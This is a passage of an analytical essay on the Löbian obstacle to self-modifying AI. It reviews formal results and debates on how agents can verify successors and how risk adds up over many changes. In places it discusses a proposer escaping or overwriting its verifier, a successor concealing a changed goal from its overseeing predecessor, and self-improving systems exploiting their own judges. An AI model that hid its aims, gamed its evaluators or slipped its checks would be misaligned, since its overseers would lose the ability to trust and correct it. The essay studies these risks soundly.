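A parent can prove part of this in any theory, by reading its successor's program and checking that it contains the same goal G and the same rule of action. It cannot prove that the successor's acts *will* serve G. So the goal can provably survive as text, and the successor may in fact pursue it faithfully, even though the parent lacks provable trust in the successor. The sceptical argument is strongest for this sense of improvement, the only one in which premises 1 and 3 are true by definition.

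### Self-reference among the limits on self-improvement

Yampolskiy includes Löb's theorem in a long list of arguments against recursive self-improvement, whose possibility he called unproven in 2015. Some of these arguments do bound capability. Physics limits the speed and memory of any computer, and a program that already plays checkers perfectly cannot get better at checkers. The argument from Löb's theorem concerns verification. He writes that a sufficiently expressive formal system cannot know that everything it proves is true, and that it would need this ability to verify that its modified versions still serve the original goal of getting smarter (premises 3 and 4). This limits how smart the system can get only if it never makes a change it has not verified.

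He also relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can determine, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as great intelligence. But he applies the theorem to a system that searches through all possible programs, and he grants that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem.

Another argument rests on a bound due to Mahoney. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program that would print it. Given the first version of a self-improving program and the number n, one can recover the nth version by running the rewrites from the start. Writing n takes about log n digits, so the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is right if knowledge means information that was not implicit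 in the first version. But a table of the first million primes has very low complexity, since a short program prints it, and a machine that has worked out the table can instantly answer questions that used to take it hours. The bound also applies only to a closed system. If a program reads books or runs experiments, it takes in new information, and the first version and n no longer determine what it becomes.

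Yampolskiy's most direct argument is an informal proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program that cannot solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its way of solving the problem, so it could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would show that no child ever learns to multiply. The argument changes the meaning of "can solve" from what the program does as it stands to everything it might do after any number of changes. In the wider sense the program's ability never grows, but only because the definition already counts all its future improvements.

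### Diminishing returns

Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, pairs a theorem about capability with a set of theorems about logic. He considers a sequence of systems S₁, S₂ and so on, each of which solves every task that the previous one solved. Tasks are drawn from a fixed probability distribution μ, and the capability of the nth system, U(n), is the probability that it can solve a randomly drawn task. His main theorem is that the gains U(n + 1) − U(n) tend to zero. This follows because U never falls and never exceeds 1, so the gains add up to at most 1, and an infinite series of non-negative numbers with a finite sum must have terms that tend to zero.

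This is correct, but it still allows very large improvement. Successive systems that solve half of all tasks, then three quarters, then seven eighths, and so on satisfy the theorem, and they come as close as one likes to solving everything. Their gains shrink because a system's score cannot exceed 1. The result also depends on a fixed distribution of tasks, and Majumdar suggests studying environments that evolve as the systems become more capable. He also says that the proof does not use the logical part of the paper.

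In the logical part, each system reasons in a consistent theory Tₙ that contains arithmetic, and a logical task is a sentence that the system must prove or refute. By Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every such theory leaves some sentence undecided, so every system in the sequence leaves some logical task unsolved. By Löb's theorem, a system also cannot prove its own soundness schema. Majumdar's conclusion that a system cannot solve these tasks at all requires the further assumption that it can solve a logical task only by a proof or refutation in its own theory.

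The result is weaker than it may sound, because each theory may leave a different sentence undecided. Suppose that T₁ is PA, and that each later theory adds as an axiom the next true sentence from a list of all the sentences of arithmetic. Each theory leaves something undecided, yet every sentence is decided at some stage. However, no program could generate this sequence. If a program generated all the theories by itself, a program could also list every axiom the system would ever adopt, and Rosser's theorem would apply to all those axioms together. If they are consistent together, there is a single sentence that no version of the system will ever prove or refute. This limits what a closed self-improver can prove, whether or not it requires proofs before it changes itself. The effect on the system's performance depends on how often its tasks require it to decide such sentences, which the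 theorem does not determine.

### Certifying general intelligence

In the other paper, *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) asks whether an agent could certify that it has artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget, so an agent can have AGI for one distribution but not another. His theorem is that no program, given any agent's description, can always determine correctly whether that agent has AGI in this sense, so no agent can contain such a program. He concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying that it, or its modified successor, is generally intelligent. He allows that an agent may still improve its measured performance on the tasks it meets.

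The theorem is only about certification, and its proof uses Rice's theorem, not Löb's. It rules out a certifier that gives the right verdict on every agent. A self-improver could use a weaker procedure that approves only good successors and gives no verdict on the many it cannot judge. Improvement continues if the procedure approves at least one successor at each stage.

The proof's use of Rice's theorem is also doubtful. Rice's theorem concerns programs in general, including those that run for ever, while Majumdar's agents must by definition keep within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks and every agent has to finish each of them within a fixed number of steps, one can calculate an agent's score by running it on all the tasks. The proof therefore needs a further assumption, such as an unlimited supply of tasks.

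### A program that works on its own code

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use self-reference to construct a program that modifies itself. They rely on Kleene's second recursion theorem, which guarantees that one can write programs that obtain and use their own source code. Their program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same. They prove that a finite series of such modifications can turn any program of this form into any other, and that the series can change the rules by which the program modifies itself. Every part of the program can therefore be modified, but the proof doesn't show that any modification is an improvement, since worse programs are just as reachable as better ones.

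Zhang and colleagues then discuss two formal obstacles. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine in general whether a modification is an improvement. Their program avoids this by scoring only what happens within the simulated steps, which it can always compute. The Löbian obstacle prevents the program from fully certifying a successor, so they ask only for approximate trust over the same limited period. In their judgement, such constraints bound recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". In exchange, they say, the system gives up any guarantee of the best possible result and can only approach it as the simulation gets longer. They reject premise 1, and theirs is the only 2026 paper discussed here that addresses the Löbian obstacle by name.

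Their diagnosis of the obstacle is less convincing. They attribute both the obstacle and the failure of present-day systems to keep improving themselves to the lack of a self-model, an accurate internal representation of how a system works and will respond to changes. But the parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has its successor's entire program and can prove exactly when the successor will act. The parent lacks only the inference from "T proves that this act is safe" to "this act is safe", which more knowledge of the program would not supply.

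### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rejected the sceptical conclusion before any of these papers appeared. In the fifth footnote of the paper that named the obstacle, they warned against reading it as "We think this Gödelian difficulty will block AI". They were studying an agent that uses proof to approve successors like itself, and the difficulty of designing one does not stop anyone from building AI that works differently.

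The announcement post acknowledges that the paper's content is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defends the model with a comparison to chess. Describing a perfect player with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who cannot describe such a player has misunderstood the game and has no hope of building a real one. Similarly, someone who cannot say how an idealised agent would approve its successors is far from building a stable self-modifying agent. The post says the comparison may fail. The argument depends on the words "stable" and "approve", so a builder who cares only about performance can ignore it.

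Commenters on the post made the same distinction. When one remarked that humans are intelligent and hardly troubled by Löb's theorem, another replied, "Nobody said you needed to solve the Lob problem to build an AGI." On this view, the problem is one for Friendly AI, the term then used for AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way as it changes.

One critic in that discussion raised a deeper objection, accepting this aim but doubting the model. The critic said one could also picture a self-improving AI as something like the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights according to which games it wins. They saw no reason to think the proof-based agent was the picture most relevant to safe AI, and with so many candidates, the chance of having picked the right one seemed tiny. The reply was that a precise model is useful even if it is wrong, because one can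 say exactly where it fails. For instance, a design that separates the part that suggests actions from the part that verifies them works for logical proof but fails for agents that maximise expected utility, because new evidence can overturn a probabilistic conclusion but not a proof. That is a reason to study the obstacle, but it does not support premise 1 as a description of the machines people will actually build.

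## Improvement without a proof about the successor

A designer can let a system change itself on evidence that the change is good, without requiring proof. A less drastic option is to keep requiring proof for the agent's ordinary actions and give up only the general proof about its successor.

### Changes accepted on evidence

Suppose an agent keeps a set of test problems and replaces its program whenever a new version solves more of them. It runs both versions and compares their scores. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the agent never infers that a statement is true from the fact that the new version has proved it. In the register example, A1 could write several candidates for A0, try each on a thousand other puzzles about sums and products, and keep the one that solved the most. A1 would then have good reason, though no proof, to expect a correct pair next time.

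Self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 work in this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, is named after a proof-based design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, but it scores new versions on programming tasks instead of proving that they are better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in which models revise their own outputs, train on data they have generated, or rewrite the software around them. As framing, not as evidence, it cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. That figure measures who writes the code, and a laboratory could reach 80% without its research going any faster. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now choosing which research problems matter.

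In their survey, Chen and colleagues also rank the signals a system can use to judge whether a change was good, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom, and find that demonstrated improvement follows this ranking. Training on self-generated answers works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but degrades elsewhere. Systems that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judges. In nearly all the papers, people still audit the outcome. The evidence for improvement without proof is therefore strongest where, as with the registers, something other than the successor can check its output.

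Self-reference limits tests as well as proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate, meaning any program that accepts or rejects every proposed change. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no gate is both sound and complete when the candidates can refer to the gate. A simple version of the argument uses a candidate D that runs the gate on D's own code. D performs worse than the current system if the gate accepts it and better if the gate rejects it, so the gate is either unsound or incomplete.

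This holds even if the designers have specified the goal perfectly, so better tests don't remove the problem. It doesn't arise in a narrower setting where the gate judges a finite list of candidates by running each for a limited number of steps, because D cannot finish running the gate within its own step limit. A gate can also stay sound but miss some improvements, as a proof-based agent does.

### A fixed verifier and a changing proposer

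Fallenstein and Soares build their agents from two parts. The proposer, which they call the suggester, is an intelligent program that nobody fully trusts. Given an observation o, it returns either an error or an action a, together with a formal proof in T of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).

EU stands for expected utility, and f is a policy that assigns a default action to each observation. The verifier is a fixed program that checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the default, which can be to do nothing.

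If T's theorems are true, the agent never does worse than the default, whatever the proposer returns, because it departs from the default only to take an action that T proves to be at least as good. This argument doesn't depend on how the proposer works, so a designer who accepts it for a random text generator has the same reason to accept it for a superhuman mathematician.

The agent itself cannot use the argument. Suppose it wants to replace its proposer P with a better one, P′. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's rule requires a proof for every action, including this one. The proof for installing P′ would need T's own soundness schema, because P′ hasn't proposed any actions yet. The rule therefore forbids the upgrade, even though the verifier would stay the same.

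An exemption to the rule could let the agent replace its proposer without proof, as long as the verifier, the default policy and the theory T stay the same. The agent can retrain or rewrite the proposer as often as it likes and use tests to choose among candidates. A misleading test might leave it with a proposer that finds fewer useful actions, but every outward action still has to pass the verifier. Most of the growth in capability can take place in the proposer, where changes no longer need proofs.

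The exemption is safe only if the proposer can do nothing except propose. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* distinguished making arbitrary calculations from running arbitrary code, since arbitrary code can alter other calculations on the same machine. A proposer that could overwrite the verifier, or send messages over a network while it searched, would be acting unchecked. But confining it is an ordinary engineering problem, because proving that one program cannot write to another's memory doesn't require T to prove its own soundness.

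The guarantee is also weak because the verifier compares each action with the default, not with what the old proposer would have found. If the default is to do nothing, an agent with a worse proposer can accomplish far less than it did before and still satisfy the guarantee.

The same commenter worried that restrictions which keep an AI from breaking itself might also keep it from being really smart. This seems mistaken for the proposer, which can be any program, but the worry is justified for the verifier. If the agent uses PA, the verifier will reject a program whose halting depends on Goodstein's theorem, even when the proposer has found a ZF proof that the program halts.

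The exemption also treats two similar acts differently. The agent may install P′ in itself, but it may not build a second machine with the same verifier and with P′ as its proposer, because the exemption doesn't cover ordinary actions such as building a machine. This conflicts with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's aim of having agents treat their own machinery as part of the world.

### Approving any successor that keeps the check

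A designer can remove this difference by extending the exemption to whole agents. Under the wider rule, an agent may do b if T proves Safe(b), or if b builds an agent that follows this same rule with T. The rule can refer to itself because a program can refer to its own text, and the parent can read a successor's code to confirm that it follows the rule. Such agents can approve copies of themselves indefinitely without moving to weaker theories.

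The wider rule resembles the standard Approved(b), which Löb's theorem turned into approval of everything, but it doesn't fail in the same way. Approved(b) counted a proof of approval as approval, whereas the new clause depends only on a program's text. Writing 1 and 7 in the registers builds no agent, so the rule still requires a proof that doing so is safe.

A successor can keep the check while changing the code that performs it. If it has a new verifier V′, the parent could require a proof in T that whenever V′ accepts a proof of Safe(b), T also proves Safe(b). This claim is about which proofs exist, not whether their conclusions are true, so the soundness schema isn't needed. A faster proof checker would meet this requirement, and so would a checker for a weaker theory.

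A theory that proved more sentences of the form Safe(b) would not pass. One of the main objections is therefore that the wider rule freezes the agent's logic, so no later generation can prove more about safety than T can today, even after centuries in which stronger theories have led to no mistakes.

The rule also checks a successor's form but not its consequences. A1 could build a million copies of A0, each with the proper check, and use up the electricity that its goal requires. A designer can fix this case by also requiring a proof that the successor's default is at least as good as the parent's, as Fallenstein and Soares assume. The million copies fail this test because the electricity is gone whatever they do next. The only claim the rule would then accept without proof is that the successor's chosen actions are at least as good as its defaults, which is the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

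Even in this narrow form, the agent accepts the claim because its designer put it into the rule. Another commenter on the announcement post hoped that an agent would use rules of thumb for deciding when to gather information because it believed they worked, perhaps from experience, and not because they were "built into your nature". The same concern applies here, because if a later generation found that T proves something false, the wider rule would still let it build more agents that rely on T.

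### Acting on a conclusion without proving it sound

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* rejects the idea that trusting a reasoner requires a proof that the reasoner is sound. It accepts Löb's theorem and the results about proof-based agents, but denies that they create an obstacle. In its argument, an agent derives its conclusions in a logic L, and when it applies them to the world, it also assumes that what L proves is true. Adding this assumption to L gives a stronger logic, L′.

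On this view, A trusts B if it relies on B's proofs in L just as it relies on its own. A doesn't have to prove that B is right to rely on L, so two agents can trust each other without either having the stronger logic. The author adds that any definition under which an agent doesn't trust itself must be faulty, since an agent that doubted all its own proofs would waste its time second-guessing them.

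This works well for theorems that one agent reports to another. If B sends A a proof in L that writing 2 and 6 is safe, A can act on it as if A had found the proof itself. Even if B believes that L is unsound and sends the proof to mislead A, A can safely use it as long as L is in fact sound. Weaver's amended rule, which lets "S proves φ" permit whatever φ permits, has much the same effect.

The idea is harder to apply when A must decide whether to build an agent B that will act on its own. If A may act only on proofs in L, it cannot prove that B's future actions will be safe, so the obstacle returns. If A may also act on proofs in L′, it can prove this, because L′ includes the assumption that L's theorems are true. But then B, which acts only on proofs in L, is weaker than A. For B to approve a successor by the same argument, B must also act on proofs in L′, and A then needs a third logic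 that proves L′ sound, which leads back to the descending chain of theories.

The author treats whether B will do what it has promised as a separate problem. In practice it often is, since machines malfunction and programs have bugs. But the obstacle remains in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, where A can read B's program and nothing malfunctions.

A designer could instead build reliance on L into A's decision rule and not into any logic A uses. A would then approve a successor because the successor acts only on proofs in L. This is the rule that approves any successor with the same check, and the earlier objections to it apply. The essay does offer a reason to choose that rule, since a designer who lets A act on proofs in L is already relying on L's soundness. But the essay gives no way for an agent that must prove Safe(b) to approve an equal.

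### What a Gödel machine can prove

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine still requires proof, and it applies that requirement to every part of the system. Its initial software includes a program for the task at hand, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the initial software itself. The searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the software, together with a proof that running that program would increase utility. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite. No one has built a complete Gödel machine.

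Schmidhuber calls the sentence that the searcher must prove the target theorem. Write M for the machine as it is, N for the machine after the rewrite, and u for the utility to be expected from now on. The machine may rewrite itself only if

T ⊢ u(N) > u(M).

Letting M continue includes the possibility that M will find a different rewrite later. So if the axioms are true, the machine changes itself only when doing so is better than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber calls its rewrites globally optimal in this sense, though N may not be the best possible program. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives a relaxed form of the condition, in which u(N) need only be at least as large as u(M).

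In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify the first proof or disproof.

Suppose that a rewrite speeds up the machine's memory, so that N goes through the same computation as M, with the same outputs in the same order, in half the time. If M ever settles the conjecture, N settles it earlier and earns more, and otherwise neither earns anything. So T can prove from the two programs that u(N) is at least u(M), without predicting which proofs M will find or what further rewrites they will lead to. T also doesn't have to assume that any later proof has a true conclusion, because N would make the same mistakes as M and they cancel out in the comparison. This rewrite therefore does not need the soundness schema.

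For the strict inequality, T must also prove that M has some chance of success, since otherwise both versions might get no reward. The argument also requires a goal for which getting the same result sooner is never worse. For example, a robot's reward might be the length of its working life. If M would one day drive off a cliff because of a false theorem, N would do so sooner, and T cannot rule this out without relying on its own soundness. A deadline causes the same difficulty, because a faster N has time for proofs that M would never have reached, so its outputs are no longer the same as M's.

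Suppose that the rewrite gives N a better proof searcher, which tries proofs in a different order. The whole benefit is that N finds theorems that M would find much later or never. To show that N is better than M, T must prove that the further rewrites N bases on these theorems will raise utility, and that requires the soundness schema. Because N and M may make different rewrites, their possible mistakes no longer cancel in the comparison. Fallenstein and Soares reach the same conclusion about a Gödel machine that tries to rewrite itself into another with the same theory.

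Fallenstein and Soares also describe a problem that arises when the machine compares a rewrite with simply continuing. T cannot prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent Gödel machine could prove the target theorem for any rewrite, so it might by luck install the best possible policy. T therefore cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than letting the machine continue. The relaxed inequality would help little, because the rewrite would still have to be as good as the best possible policy. Their own agents avoid this problem when the default is a simple action, such as doing nothing.

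Their argument has exceptions. Once the machine has found and verified a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, it can compare printing the proof now with continuing to search. Every alternative takes longer, so even in the best case it earns less than 1/t. T can prove this by arithmetic, so the machine may rewrite itself into a program that prints the proof and stops. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't rule out rewrites whose value can be calculated directly in T, or those that only speed up what the machine would have done anyway.

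In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a machine with unlimited resources must ignore improvements "whose effectiveness it cannot prove". He connects this with Gödel's incompleteness results and mentions pathological environments in which the machine could never prove a target theorem. He also says that the machine can exploit provably good speed-ups in any part of its initial software, and the faster memory is one of these. The better proof searcher is a more troubling case than the pathological environments, because it is an ordinary improvement that would be useful to any self-improving system.

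The machine does not have to remain proof-based. In *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, Schmidhuber notes that it may make rewrites that destroy its own proof searcher. Near a deadline, for example, the machine might prove in T that it will do better if it deletes the searcher and gives all its time to the task. A successor without the searcher no longer has to prove anything before it acts. Unlike an agent that approves successors by their form, the Gödel machine runs into Löb's theorem because it evaluates every change by its consequences, including changes to the rule for evaluating changes.

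*Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, a more recent attempt to connect Gödel machines with a program that simulates and modifies itself, doesn't remove the limit. It replaces that program's methods for evaluating and modifying itself, and adds the axioms and the utility function as data that the program can read but not change. The paper argues that the two designs are equivalent and that the optimality guarantee carries over. If they are equivalent, the limit carries over too, and the program cannot prove that a better proof searcher is worth installing when the searcher's value lies in theorems not yet found.

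### The argument from humans

People improve their methods without first proving that their future judgements will be correct. Mathematicians adopted set theory without proving its soundness from the methods they already used, and scientists take up new instruments and statistical techniques because they seem to work. If Löb's theorem prevented every reasoner from improving without such a proof, it would have prevented these improvements too. The human case is therefore a counterexample to any claim that self-reference alone prevents improvement.

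A commenter on the announcement post said the problem has little bearing on humans because they can't, or don't, modify themselves much yet. This is true of their brains, but people have changed nearly everything else about how they reason, including their notations, their computers and the institutions that check their work. A scientific community looks more like a fast-changing proposer paired with a slow-changing verifier than like an agent that replaces itself all at once.

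Benja Fallenstein gave a different answer in the discussion of the same post. Fallenstein argued that evolution had to produce creatures that could plan and predict their own behaviour, but not with extremely high reliability. It never had to build an agent that would keep following a given goal through a very large number of self-modifications. Fallenstein therefore saw little reason to think that understanding the human solution would bring anyone close to a decision theory for a self-modifying Friendly AI, or that an AGI project would have to overcome the obstacle first.

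Fallenstein concedes that a system can become more capable without provable trust in its successors, and disputes only that humans are a good model for preserving a goal. Human experience supports Fallenstein on this point. People give up aims they once expected to hold for life, and organisations drift from their founders' purposes. Parents have no guarantee that their children will share their values, and the children often don't.

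Humans can also lose confidence in a method, which gives them a protection that the proof-based agent lacks. Someone who adopts a bad statistical technique usually keeps enough judgement to notice that its predictions fail and go back to the old one. That protection depends on the change leaving the person's judgement intact, and a self-modifying system may change the part of itself that would have noticed the mistake.

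## What is lost when improvements are accepted without proof

A system that accepts changes on evidence may accept one that damages its own judgement, and each further change repeats that risk. Yudkowsky argues for proof because of this repetition. In the discussion below *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he described the aim as "a billion successive self-modifications" without a significant new risk of critical failure at each one.

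### How small risks add up

Suppose each change has a probability p of ruining the system, independently of the other changes, and that nobody notices or can undo a failure. The chance of surviving n changes is then (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. With 10,000 changes and a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, the system has about a 37% chance of survival. Cutting the risk to 1 in a million raises this to about 99%. A 99% chance over a billion changes would require a risk of about 1 in 100 billion per change.

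Testing can hardly show that a new version's failure rate is as low as 1 in a million. If the version passes N independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Supporting a rate of 1 in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, and every trial has to resemble the conditions in which the version will be used.

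Proofs carry a different kind of risk because they all depend on the same axioms. If T's axioms are true and the proof checker works, every change with a proof of safety is safe. So if there is a 1% chance that an axiom is false or the checker has a bug, the system has at least a 99% chance of survival, however many changes it makes this way.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that self-modification will, at least at first, take place inside a computer chip, where events are almost perfectly predictable. But Safe(b) is usually also a claim about the world outside the chip, so T needs axioms about that world too. These axioms may be accurate in one setting and false in the next, so each new setting brings a risk that proof does not reduce. The case for proof is strongest for claims about code, such as that a rewritten program still computes the same function.

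The argument also runs into the Löbian obstacle when extended over a billion steps. No designer could examine the billionth version, because a far more capable system will have built it on principles the designer doesn't understand. The designer has to reason that the first version builds only safe successors, that these do the same, and so on. The first version can't understand the billionth either, so it needs the same reasoning to approve its own successor, and that reasoning requires the soundness schema.

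### Falling, shared and reversible risks

The 37% figure also assumes that the risk stays the same from one change to the next. One commenter noted that with risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. Another asked what would make the risks fall so fast, since outside help seemed unlikely to arrive in time. Risks that shrink too slowly can still add up without limit. With risks of 1/100, 1/200, 1/300 and so on, a system would eventually fail, though it would have about an 81% chance of surviving a billion changes. It is hard to say whether real risks would fall, because a more capable system is better at checking its successors, but those successors are also harder to check.

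A graduate student in machine learning suggested using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Fallenstein worked out how this might apply. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the quality of the system, with 0 meaning a catastrophe from which the system cannot recover. Suppose that no change lowers the expected value of X. Since X never exceeds 1, the probability that X is above 0 at any later time is at least its expected value at that time, which is at least its starting value. A system that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never failing, although any single change might ruin it.

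For example, each change might either destroy the system or move X halfway to 1. If the expected value of X stays constant, the first change carries a risk of about 0.5%, the next about 0.25%, and the total risk over all changes is 1%. Fallenstein thought that this mostly restated the problem, since it doesn't tell a designer how to make the condition hold. Yudkowsky asked where the underlying guarantees would come from, because statistical testing seemed to work only while new cases resembled the old ones. The student correctly answered that not all statistical tests need that assumption. Any test still needs some assumption that connects past cases to future ones.

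Failures may also have a common cause. If a system checks all its changes with the same method, and there is a 1% chance that the method is badly flawed, the system has about a 99% chance of survival however many changes it makes, provided that a sound method lets no harmful change through. Evidence, like proof, can therefore keep the total risk from growing with the number of changes. But a common flaw can also defeat several safeguards at once. Chen and colleagues count self-confirming loops, in which a system judges its own errors to be correct, among the typical failures of current self-improving systems.

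A failure that someone can undo doesn't end the series of changes. Suppose the old version keeps running, watches the new one, and catches 99 of every 100 harmful changes before they do lasting damage. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per change then becomes 1 in a million, and the chance of surviving 10,000 changes rises from 37% to 99%. This calculation holds only if the old version catches the most dangerous changes at least as reliably as the rest, and it is especially likely to miss a change that makes the new version conceal its aims.

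### Could a capable AI solve the problem itself?

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that anyone needs to solve the problem in advance. He imagines an agent A that shares its designers' values and reasons as well as they do. When A considers whether to build B, it estimates how much good B would do, as it would estimate any other quantity. Its estimate won't be predictably too high or too low, and A will balance reliability and efficiency as its designers would want. Christiano concludes that people will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can safely leave it to the AI.

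He also thinks talk of billions of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then it is so much better at designing AI that its earlier work is obsolete. If ten changes are enough, each can carry a 1 in 1,000 risk and the system still has a 99% chance of surviving them all. A gain of 30% is large for a single change, but even at 1% each, it would take only about 264 changes to reach the same productivity.

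Counting changes this way doesn't settle the matter, because one large improvement may consist of a thousand small edits. If each edit carried an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, ten such improvements would again leave a 37% chance that none fails. Christiano answers that ordinary software also has many small features, and that the failures of related changes are highly correlated.

Most bugs also don't worry Christiano, because they make a program misbehave where people can see it. The dangerous kind leaves the program working almost exactly as intended but changes its goal, which gives it a reason to hide the change. Christiano thinks this narrow class of bug is much easier to avoid than bugs in general. His argument fits hand-written programs better than systems that train their successors, because a successor that only appears to share the goal may score as well in training as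 one that does.

In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein accepted much of Christiano's argument and came to find the following plan plausible. An agent that is as good as people at the relevant mathematics and philosophy improves itself ten or twenty times. If each improvement makes it 30% more effective, it ends up 13 or 190 times as effective. Each version watches the next for reasoning errors and attempts at deception, and shuts it down if necessary. The last version then designs a method of reasoning reliable enough for a longer series of more radical changes. Fallenstein added that the agent's design must be clean enough for its makers, and so for the agent, to understand how it works, a condition Christiano hadn't mentioned.

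Fallenstein still had doubts about the first agent. Its makers would need good reason to believe that it pursues the goals they gave it and that it reasons well about problems unlike any in its tests. According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky worried mainly about the goals. As for the reasoning, he initially thought that an agent would keep its goals through an intelligence explosion if it had proved fifty theorems that leading mathematicians judged correct and insightful. Fallenstein thought this test was too narrow. For example, it doesn't show what the agent would do if it discovered that the concepts used to express its goals don't match the world. It also isn't possible to run a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many go well.

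A commenter on Christiano's essay raised what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a competence gap, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was the main issue. An AI that is excellent at programming and mathematics might do most of the work of designing its successors before it can judge whether they will keep its goals. Christiano answered that it would be surprising for an AI to understand why its successors are effective but not why they are motivated to do the right things, since both depend on much the same insights. Current coding agents that rewrite their own software and keep whichever version scores best are evidence against his view, because they can find improvements without any way to judge whether a successor has the same aims. But they are much narrower than the agent Christiano described, and people still audit their work. If the gap is real, AIs will be able to improve themselves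 before they can judge their successors' goals, which makes the case for working on trust in advance much stronger.

### Self-modification with formal verification

Ordinary program verification may seem to avoid this problem. No program can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is safe, but a self-improving system can consider only modifications that are easy to analyse. For example, it can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow from one group to another whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. If no path of arrows from the starting group reaches a group containing a bad state, the modification is safe. A program can check the whole diagram because it is finite, and similar techniques have worked well for complex software.

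The technique deals with undecidability, a different problem from the Löbian obstacle. It works when the diagram can cover everything the new program might do. It is much less useful when the new program will learn about the world, find its own proofs and design further programs, because the old program must then justify the claim that the new one will reason correctly. The agent that wants to install a better proof searcher must justify such a claim even if no step of its work is undecidable.

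Fallenstein gives the theorem prover Milawa as an example of a real system that replaces its own verifier. Milawa starts with a small verifier, and a user can install a new one that accepts proofs in a more powerful language by proving that it accepts only theorems the old one would also have accepted in some form. The user can then replace the new verifier in the same way. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the code that carries out each replacement is in a protected layer that never changes, so the proof doesn't have to cover that code.

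Fallenstein thinks such a protected layer, which only people could modify, might be enough while AI systems are still helping programmers with low-level tasks. It seems a poor fit for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent would be tied to one architecture and would have to treat part of its own machinery as separate from everything it can affect.

For that kind of agent, Fallenstein expected to reserve something like proof for decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic. An AI that needs a database program might choose its algorithms by informal reasoning and then formally verify that the finished code meets its specification. Most of its ingenuity would go into choosing the algorithms, where a mistake would only make the program less efficient.

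### What no automatic gate can do

The risks described so far are that a check might go wrong. Some errors are unavoidable, because no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else when candidates can refer to the gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, proves this. In the simplest version of the proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than the current program.

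Moser and colleagues show that several apparent remedies don't help. A search program that only has to find one improvement in a list, rather than judge every candidate, can still fail even with access to the code that produces the list. The list might contain a single candidate of any interest, which outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 if it doesn't. Letting the gate toss coins and tolerating a one-third chance of error doesn't help either, because a program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which can't exist. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a system to construct a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists, and a system that sees which proposals pass can gradually learn to predict the gate.

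Their proofs use Kleene's recursion theorem, not Löb's theorem. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and it stops a parent from approving even a harmless successor whose code never refers to the parent. The theorem about gates limits what any program can decide, whether it relies on tests, rules of thumb or proofs. An agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid the Löbian obstacle, as Demski and colleagues say, but it still can't have a perfect gate.

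A gate can avoid all false approvals by refusing some real improvements. In the extreme case, it refuses everything. A more useful gate accepts a candidate only with a proof, in a fixed system, that the candidate scores higher. If the system is sound, the gate never makes a false approval.

This gate still misses infinitely many improvements. A proof that a candidate beats the current program must show that the current program will never output 1, and if that program runs forever without an answer, running it can't confirm this. If a proof existed in every such case, or in all but finitely many, one could find out whether any program eventually outputs 1 by running it while searching for a proof that it never will. Turing showed that no method can do this for all programs. The missed improvements matter less in practice than their number suggests, because a designer can count a program that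 hasn't finished after an hour as a failure.

### A rising score and falling performance

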